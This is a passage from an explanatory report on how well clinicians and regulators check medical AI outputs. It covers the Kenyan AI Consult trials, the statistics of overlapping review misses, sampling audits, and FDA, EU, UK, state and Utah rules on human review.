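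WEMU reported this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the study, said treatment failures were also so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. We therefore know that AI Consult improved the notes, but not whether it made patients healthier.

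The clinicians often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. According to Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, two patients died during the earlier study who might have survived if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

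Penda learned that the timing of the check matters as much as its content. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs as soon as the clinician moves on from a field in the record, and usually returns a result within three seconds.

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than those who couldn't see its alerts. Penda then showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues, and added weekly coaching. The number of unresolved alerts fell substantially. The randomised trial added no incentives of this kind, which may be one reason clinicians fully followed so few of its alerts.

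### Two checks with the same blind spot

A hospital can also combine checks, for example by having a clinician read the answers a verifier has passed. Suppose a model's answers contain 50 errors, the verifier catches 40, and the clinician working alone would catch half of any random set of errors. If the two checks fail independently, the clinician catches five of the remaining ten, and the other five reach patients.

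But the ten errors that got past the verifier aren't a random set. They may be the subtle ones, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and a busy doctor could easily miss those too. The same two checks could then perform like this:

| Kind of error | Number | Verifier catches | Clinician alone would catch | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
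| Subtle | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 25 | 9 |

The verifier still catches 80% of the errors and the clinician 50%, but adding the clinician now removes one error, so nine reach patients instead of five.

In general, if the two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Here m₁ is 0.2 and m₂ is 0.5, so the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.2ρ. Independent checks have a ρ of 0 and miss 10% of the errors together. In the table, ρ is 0.4 and they miss 18%.

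The correlation can also be negative, and hospitals should aim for this. The doctor who made the telephone call knows that no physical examination took place, which a verifier can't detect by comparing the note with a guideline. If the clinician caught nine of the verifier's ten misses, only one error would get through. It therefore makes sense to choose a second check that draws on information the first lacks, even if its overall sensitivity is lower.

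Clinicians who are told that software has already verified an answer may read it less carefully, which could undo some of the benefit of using both checks. To find out how often clinicians and the verifier miss the same errors, a hospital could give clinicians a random sample of outputs, including some that the verifier had passed, without showing them its verdicts. Measuring the sensitivity of each check separately doesn't show this overlap.

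### Time, false alarms and skill

As models improve, reviewers spend more time for each error they catch. A reviewer who reads one answer a minute and catches half of the errors spends an average of 100 minutes per error caught if 2% of answers are wrong. If 0.2% are wrong, that rises to nearly 17 hours, even if the reviewer stays just as alert.

Editing a draft isn't always faster than writing from scratch. In Kyoto, doctors who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds sooner but took 53 seconds longer on referral letters, and both differences could be due to chance. Takayama and colleagues suggest that rigid templates suit summaries better than letters, which doctors like to write in their own way.

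Supervising AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But if the alternative is sending AMIE's plan to the patient unread, all of the supervisor's time is extra. The doctors also found supervising hard work, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than people's.

Results conflict on whether AI Consult lengthens visits. For the first study, Sofi reports a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the randomised trial the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four cents per patient, so clinicians' time matters far more than the cost of computing.

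False alarms take up time and lead people to ignore warnings. In Penda's early tests, the tool raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing, and because of a design fault, acknowledging one alert could trigger another. The developers relaxed the rule on histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, which clinicians need for almost any diagnosis. A verifier can cause the same problem. If about half of its flags are mistaken, as in the ESC cardiology study, a verifier that catches 40 errors will also flag about 45 correct claims for the clinician to check.

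A doctor who mostly approves a model's diagnoses gets less practice at making them, and may gradually become worse at spotting a wrong one. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' abilities. They cite, among other work, a 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had used AI to examine the bowel. If this happens to reviewers, a hospital could lose its safeguard without any visible change in procedure, because someone would still sign every note.

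AI Consult may instead have taught clinicians to avoid mistakes. The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues interpret as a sign of this learning. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Penda was also adjusting the alert thresholds during the first month, which could explain part of the drop. A fairer test would be to turn the tool off for a few weeks and compare clinicians' error rate with their rate before it was introduced.

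Having clinicians decide first, as they do with AI Consult, at least keeps them in practice. A hospital that uses AI drafts could get some of the same benefit by asking doctors to write some of their notes or diagnoses without AI.

### What to read in full and what to sample

Some services already vary the amount of human attention. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Mo, a chat service from the French company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations. In the rest, a doctor has to rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. Mo's approach protects patients well but needs a doctor on duty all the time.

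The evidence favours reading an output in full when the reader has something to check it against and an error could do serious harm before anyone noticed. Such outputs include drug names and doses, allergies, new diagnoses, discharge instructions and decisions about how urgently a patient needs care, as well as any answer that a verifier has flagged or that two models disagree about. Supervisors' edits did little to improve AMIE's diagnoses, so a reviewer checking a diagnosis may need to see or call the patient as well as read the note.

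Sampling is more suitable for outputs that are low-risk, easy to correct later and already accurate. Appointment reminders, plain-language versions of approved leaflets and general information about a condition are likely candidates. The sample should be random, because reading only the answers people complained about would miss the errors nobody noticed. There should also be extra checks after any change of model or prompt.

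A small audit can miss rare harmful outputs. If reviewers find no harmful output among n randomly chosen ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Before the Kenyan studies, Penda audited 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult. It could score the advice in 99 of them and found none of it unsafe, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. When experts later examined 1,000 red alerts from a newer version, they rated 11 as unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 as somewhat so. The two audits used different scales and looked at different kinds of output, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But if 1.1% of outputs were unsafe, reviewers checking 99 would find no unsafe ones about a third of the time.

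Sampling also doesn't protect patients whose messages nobody read. It helps the hospital estimate how often the model makes mistakes, so that staff can fix the cause or go back to reading every message. It is a reasonable substitute for full review only where mistakes can safely be corrected later.

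## What do medical device and AI regulators require of human review?

In the United States, software that advises doctors can stay outside medical device regulation if, among other things, the doctor can check its advice. The European Union requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it. Neither the United States, the European Union nor the United Kingdom sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Their rules mostly cover what the reviewer can see and do, and only some give manufacturers a reason to test whether the review works.

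### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software. In December 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides, list the four criteria that a software function has to meet:

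1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
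4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

A function that fails even one of these criteria remains a device. The first criterion does not concern human review, so a model that interprets scans is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks its output. Many language models read only text and can meet it. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern.

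Software that meets all four criteria needs no FDA clearance, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether it meets them. Under one exception set by Congress, the health secretary can return a function to FDA oversight, after a public comment period, if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What counts as independent review

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of the criteria. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a correction on 29 January. It isn't legally binding. The full text, which a regulatory consultancy reproduces in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends four things for the fourth criterion:

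- The software or its labelling states the purpose, the intended user and the intended patients.
- It identifies the medical information that the software needs as input.
- It describes in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and on what data.
- Each output shows the relevant facts about the patient and points out anything missing or unexpected.

In one FDA example, a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease isn't a device. It identifies the guideline it follows, explains how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and reports missing data. In another example, a tool ranks depression treatments by their results in clinical studies. This tool is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient, even though the decision isn't urgent and the doctor should have enough time and training. The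 examples differ in what the doctor could look up, and neither considers whether doctors actually do so.

A language model that answers from memory will have difficulty meeting this criterion. Many products rely on another company's model, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that little may be known about that model's training data. The model can write a plausible explanation for its advice, but the explanation may not be the real basis for it. A retrieval system has an advantage because it can show the guideline passage it used.

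However, showing a source doesn't guarantee a good review. A tool could meet the FDA's recommendations and still mislead its users, as CORA's citations seemed to do in the dermatology study.

The FDA takes automation bias into account, including errors of both commission and omission, and considers how automated a function is and how urgent the decision is. Under its guidance, developers may need to test the software with users only "in some cases", but the guidance doesn't specify which cases or what result would be good enough. The fourth criterion therefore requires that a professional can review the advice, but only occasionally requires evidence that they can do it well. A developer wouldn't have to run experiments like those that counted how many hallucinations clinicians noticed.

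### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the FDA's reading of the third criterion, software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but may not give a specific diagnosis or treatment. A tool that names one treatment therefore fails this criterion and is still legally a device. But since January 2026 the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

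The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another example is software that suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. In several examples, a professional is supposed to review, revise and finalise the output.

This policy depends on a medical judgement that the software may get wrong. A model that misses a plausible second diagnosis also presents only one, so the doctor sees no alternative to compare it with.

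The 2026 guidance also moved urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, since a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 6 January version still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place, which the National Law Review thought might be an oversight. The FDA removed a leftover reference later that month. Urgency still counts against a tool, as these pairs from the guidance show:

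| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversight continues |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates 90-day and one-year risks after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

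The FDA's reasoning fits the evidence that time pressure makes errors of judgement larger. But the criterion covers how urgent the decision is, not how much work the reviewer has. A doctor with 60 draft replies to approve before going home may have less time for each than a colleague handling one urgent case. In the FDA's examples, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training".

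### Tools for patients

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. According to the guidance, software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about disease meets the definition of a device. Other FDA policies determine whether the agency enforces the device rules, and it doesn't for some low-risk software. The FDA has promised to add examples to those policies "as appropriate".

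Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, and a company can describe its chatbot as a source of general information even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The 2026 guidance doesn't explain when such a conversation becomes a recommendation that the FDA would regulate. It therefore gives patients, who normally have no professional to check the answer, less specific protection than it gives doctors.

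### Testing a dose recommendation

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest antibiotic doses for patients with reduced kidney function. Applying the four criteria to this invented tool gives the following:

| Criterion | The tool could pass if it | It would fail if it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | reads a single laboratory result for kidney function | analyses a continuous stream of measurements |
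| 2. Medical information | uses the patient's weight, diagnosis and the approved drug label | relies on information that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | lists the label's dosing options for a doctor | gives one specific dose, or advises the patient directly |
| 4. Independent review | shows the label text, the patient's values and any missing data | hides the basis for the dose, or the doctor needs the answer within minutes |

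The third row is the most difficult. A doctor usually wants one dose, and a tool that gives one would be a device, but the FDA wouldn't enforce the rules if that dose were the only clinically appropriate one. A single appropriate dose is plausible when the label fixes the dose for a certain level of kidney function, but less so when the label gives a range and the choice depends on how severe the infection is. The FDA's antibiotic example is about choosing a drug, so it doesn't settle the question for doses.

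The tool would more clearly count as a device if the patient used it. The FDA lists software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose as a device, because the user isn't a professional and the decision is urgent.

The fourth criterion encourages designs that show the label text on the same screen as the model's answer. If the label says to give the drug every 24 hours and the model suggests every 12, a doctor can then see the difference at once. But the criteria concern what the software is for, not whether each answer is right, so a tool that met all four wouldn't become a device just because it once suggested a tenfold overdose.

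### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came years later.

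*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts software functions by two measures of risk: how independently the function acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The four levels of independence are information that doesn't direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

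Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several examples of low and high risk. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high-risk even though the software only provides information. When software acts without supervision, starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection. The dose tool above would probably be fairly high-risk, at least for drugs where a wrong dose can do serious harm.

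Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer doesn't make it less directive. The FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge the answers, and whether a similar risk arises when generalists use tools in a specialist's field.

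The first measure treats supervised action as less risky than autonomous action. Lenz compares this with the established method for assessing device risks, in which the probability of harm rises as oversight decreases. Supervision reduces risk only if the supervisor catches errors, but the doctors who supervised Google's AMIE rarely improved its diagnoses. A device whose supervisor approves nearly everything would be rated less risky than it is unless the FDA also assessed how well the supervision works.

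### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering an assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify. It would start with benchmarks covering ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose and expresses uncertainty when it should. Other areas are calculations, such as adjusting doses for weight or kidney function, and communication, which includes automation bias. For systems that carry out several steps themselves, the benchmarks would test whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

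Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, with five possible methods:

| Method | What happens | Does it test review in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patient data | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during normal care, but its outputs don't affect care | No |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Only if a clinician reviews the outputs as part of the test |
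| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases | Not normally, since they judge outputs instead of using them |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as clinicians or patients use the device | Yes, if the study is designed to measure it |

The last column is an interpretation, not part of the FDA's paper. Shadow deployment can show how often a device is wrong, but nobody has the chance to correct its errors or be misled by them. The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device, so a developer could thoroughly test a device meant for supervised use without testing how well people supervise it.

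The agency would judge the "final user-facing device", not the underlying model alone. That device could in principle include the screen where clinicians read and approve the model's output. To test the model and the clinicians' review together, a developer could plant errors in some outputs and count how many the clinicians correct, as in the trials described earlier.

### Monitoring after release

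The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, watch for declining performance, and have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. Another question is how a manufacturer would notice that its supplier had changed the model.

Innolitics favours this exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells help with FDA submissions and acknowledges that lighter testing before release would save money for the kind of client it serves. Its argument is still somewhat persuasive for models that change every few months, but early patients would bear the extra risk. Lenz notes that the FDA has endorsed similar exchanges but been reluctant to use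 them in practice.

Sample size also matters. If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 serious errors a month for a device that produces 10,000 outputs a month. Comparing the model's drafts in the sample with the versions the clinician approved would also show which errors the clinician corrected, missed or introduced.

One of the paper's 26 questions is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring. The FDA expects experts who grade a device's answers to be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer, and would expect the same of a language model used as a grader. But even an independent model may make the same errors as the device, as the comparisons of model judges showed.

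### Who should be responsible?

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of comments on the paper by the deadline of 19 October. Groups representing health care providers argue that developers should be responsible for a device's safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for errors in the model, because no single clinic sees them often enough to measure them, but the developer doesn't decide how many drafts a doctor has to approve in an hour.

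In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating every tool for patients as higher-risk. It wants the FDA to consider how an output leads to a clinical decision, including whether a human reviewer is involved and how qualified that person is. This would be better than considering only who the user is. However, qualifications are a poor substitute for measured performance, since wrong AI suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists.

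In its response to the FDA, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, according to its own press release. The AMA set out a more detailed position in its 13 October framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

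The framework covers what the AI does, the evidence that it can do it, what it may do under what oversight, and who is accountable. Accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who can't see the source of a recommendation would therefore be less accountable than one who ignored a clear warning. The framework isn't binding, and the evidence it recommends concerns the AI more directly than the person overseeing it.

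At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on AI tools that support clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the association wants standards for how these tools cite evidence and how developers validate them. It also wants audits every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

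Congress may change which AI products the FDA oversees. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of a bill called the PATIENT AI Act, with comments due by 1 December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the bill would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which fall under the federal office for health information technology, and would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. Until Congress passes a new law, the four criteria from 2016 still apply, as do the state laws and professional duties that bind individual clinicians.

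### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment will be high-risk. EU device law usually requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess such software, and the AI Act counts AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires manufacturers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

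Awareness may not help much, since flawed advice still misled the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. The word "effectively" suggests that a warning on the screen and a short course shouldn't be enough for a manufacturer to comply, and Article 9 requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against measures they set in advance. An assessor could therefore ask for evidence that oversight works, but Article 14 doesn't specify how to measure this or what result is acceptable.

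Existing device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. So they can't leave an avoidable error in the software and rely on an instruction to check every answer. They also need clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended in normal use. For a tool that drafts text for a doctor to approve, normal use includes the doctor's review, so a study of the software alone would miss part of it.

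The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during its assessment under these device rules, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second approval and can keep one set of technical documents. Neither law's device requirements apply to a general chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even if a doctor uses it that way.

Article 14 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed an amendment that delays this to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, the amendment moves the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Only the version in the EU's Official Journal binds manufacturers.

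In December 2025 the European Commission made a separate proposal that could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, don't apply directly. The EU would then have to put any oversight rules it wanted to keep into device law.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, and no British law has an equivalent to Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under general device regulations from 2002. Makers of most devices in the lowest-risk class declare their own compliance and then register with the agency, so no outside body has to examine the product first.

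The London patient's case shows the weakness of this approach, because Annie's low-risk registration provided for a reviewer but not for what happened after the reviewer found an error.

In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England treats products that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices and expects clinicians to check the output. NHS safety standards, which cover health software more generally, require both the manufacturer and the organisation using a product to list the ways it could harm patients, choose controls and keep a written safety case. A clinician must be responsible for the process.

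These standards could produce better evidence than the device registration does. If a hospital lists clinician review as its control against invented diagnoses, it should explain in its safety case why that control is good enough. An audit comparing approved notes with the recordings would be convincing evidence, but a policy telling doctors to read their notes would not. The standards don't require such an audit or set a target for the share of errors doctors should catch.

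The MHRA is working on new rules. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in health care, and the commission's recommendations are due in 2026. It also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how to assess products that don't fit the existing rules well.

### The World Health Organization

Governments don't have to follow guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). Its 2021 guidance on AI in health says people should remain in control of medical decisions. In 2024, WHO published more specific guidance on large multimodal models, the group of generative models that includes most current chatbots. It warned that automation bias could lead professionals and patients to overlook errors.

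In addition to individual review, the 2024 guidance recommends that governments require independent third parties to audit a model and assess its impact after it goes into large-scale use, and that the results be public. Such an audit could find errors that clinicians approved, provided the auditors had access to the patients' records as well as the model's answers.

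## What do state laws, medical boards and professional bodies expect of clinicians?

Device rules apply mainly to the companies that make medical software. A doctor who uses the software answers to a state medical board, which can restrict or withdraw a licence, and to the courts, where an injured patient can sue. US medical boards expect doctors to take responsibility for care that a model helped them provide. Utah is testing an alternative, in which software renews prescriptions and doctors eventually check only a sample.

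### Who answers for a model's mistake

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a report by the Federation of State Medical Boards, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The report isn't binding, but the federation represents 71 boards with the power to regulate doctors, as JD Supra points out. According to Law360, the doctor remains responsible even when a hospital or another employer supplied the AI.

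The federation expects a doctor to have a reason for following or rejecting a model's advice. If a model suggests halving a patient's dose of a blood thinner, a doctor who agrees should be able to explain why the lower dose suits this patient. Following the suggestion without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who keeps the full dose should record why, and the reason should normally be that following the model's advice would have fallen below the standard of care. If the model is too complex for anyone to trace how it reached its answer, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of that answer.

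This requires more of doctors than a signature. But a model can also write a convincing rationale, so a well-documented decision doesn't prove that the doctor thought it through.

Doctors have the same responsibility when they use AI scribes. They have to check the notes and will probably be accountable if an inaccurate one harms a patient. Poor record-keeping was already the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019. The federation also wants doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI in the patients' care.

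The American Medical Association (AMA) believes software can't take over this responsibility by becoming a licensed doctor. In November 2026 it presented a new policy under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. An AMA press release describes a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. But states issue medical licences, not the AMA, and some researchers want a licensing framework for AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is one of them.

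### Responsibility for errors that doctors don't see

Ashoo argues that the boards' position made sense in 2024, because doctors have always been responsible for decisions based on tests and guidelines. Since then, experiments have shown that clinicians often miss a model's errors. Ashoo also doubts that a model saves much work if the doctor has to check its whole argument before trusting the answer.

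Holding doctors responsible can make them try harder, but it can't give them more information or time. In the simulation with draft replies to patients, most of the doctors missed each error. That suggests the errors were hard to catch, or the task encouraged doctors to miss them, more than it suggests a few doctors were careless.

A malpractice claim usually depends on whether the doctor fell short of what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. If most careful colleagues would also have missed the model's error, a court might find that the doctor wasn't negligent, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer. The federation's wording is broader than that test because it makes the doctor accountable for any harm.

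The main reply to Ashoo's objection is that only a person with authority over a patient's care can be held accountable. A board can question a doctor, order retraining or suspend a licence, but these measures don't work on software. The doctor can also ask the patient another question, delay the decision or refuse to use the tool. Doctors would have less reason to do so if they weren't responsible for the outcome.

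That is a good argument for holding someone accountable, but a weaker one for holding only the doctor accountable. Medical boards regulate doctors, not software, so their rules make doctors responsible almost by default. An employed doctor may not have chosen the tool and may have no say in how many drafts arrive each hour. The AMA's October framework ties accountability to control and knowledge of the risks, so in such a case it would shift some responsibility to the hospital or the developer.

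Insurance may help an injured patient even when fault is disputed. Doctronic, the company in Utah's trial, has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. But an insurance contract doesn't bind a court, so a judge could apply a different standard.

### What hospitals are told to do

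In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to test AI tools locally, monitor them, report incidents and train staff.

Local testing matters because a tool that did well elsewhere may do worse on a hospital's own patients, as the medical probes did on new kinds of question. Monitoring can catch a decline after the supplier changes the model. Incident reports help with rare errors, since a clinic that sees one invented diagnosis can't tell whether the problem is isolated or widespread. Training is probably the weakest of the four on its own, as the Pakistani trial suggests.

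The Federation of State Medical Boards wants whoever selects a clinical AI tool to educate the doctors who use it, give them reports on its performance and regularly review how well it works. These reports would be more useful if they included the errors that reviewers missed as well as the model's error rate. Doctors could then see how much their review was helping, and a hospital would find it harder to blame one doctor for an error that most of the staff would have missed.

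### State laws in California and New York

About 40 states have laws on how far providers can use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The role of human review differs greatly among these laws.

California's AB 3030 requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

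The exemption encourages clinics to have someone read each draft, but it applies no matter how well they read it. Under AB 3030, the faulty replies that doctors approved in the simulation could have gone out without a notice, and patients would have had less reason to question them. If every message carries a notice, though, patients may stop noticing it. The federation's guidance has no such exemption, so a Californian doctor could comply with AB 3030 and still not follow the federation's recommendations.

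Another California law, SB 1120, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, but insurers can still let software approve treatment. This makes sense because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated. But a doctor who sees the software's suggested refusal first may just agree with it, and requiring a human to make the decision doesn't prevent that.

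New York lawmakers have proposed a stricter bill. Hashem Zikry writes in the Los Angeles Times that it compares medical AI to a doctor practising without a licence and could make it illegal for AI to give even basic medical guidance. Zikry is an emergency physician who also works for a health AI company, Counsel Health, so he has an interest in the outcome. He argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care.

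The bill does address a gap in the Californian laws, since nobody reviews most of the health advice that chatbots give the public. Banning this advice would prevent its errors, but it would also take good answers away from people who can't get an appointment. Zikry would instead require independent evidence of safety and security testing before release and adapt malpractice law to cover harm caused by AI.

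### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that suspend particular state rules. Doctronic's trial, which began in January 2026, is the best current test of using AI without prior review. A state can't suspend federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

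The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose a patient wants to renew apixaban, a blood thinner:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the dose.
2. The software checks the prescription with Surescripts, a US network for prescription data. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
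3. The software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The software must refer any case that is complex, raises safety concerns or contains conflicting information to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they see a clinician.

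The original list had 192 drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the trial excludes higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the list in the agreement includes apixaban and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. Doctors normally use blood tests to adjust levothyroxine, and the right dose of apixaban can depend on kidney function. Utah later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

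Doctronic argues that delays are dangerous too. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and have a higher risk of stroke. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the trial only after it had started, objected that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. It warned that patients could otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejects the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task.

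The trial should be compared with ordinary prescription renewals. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the software may ask more questions than the average doctor's office, though a doctor who knows the patient may need to ask fewer.

### How the checks shrink

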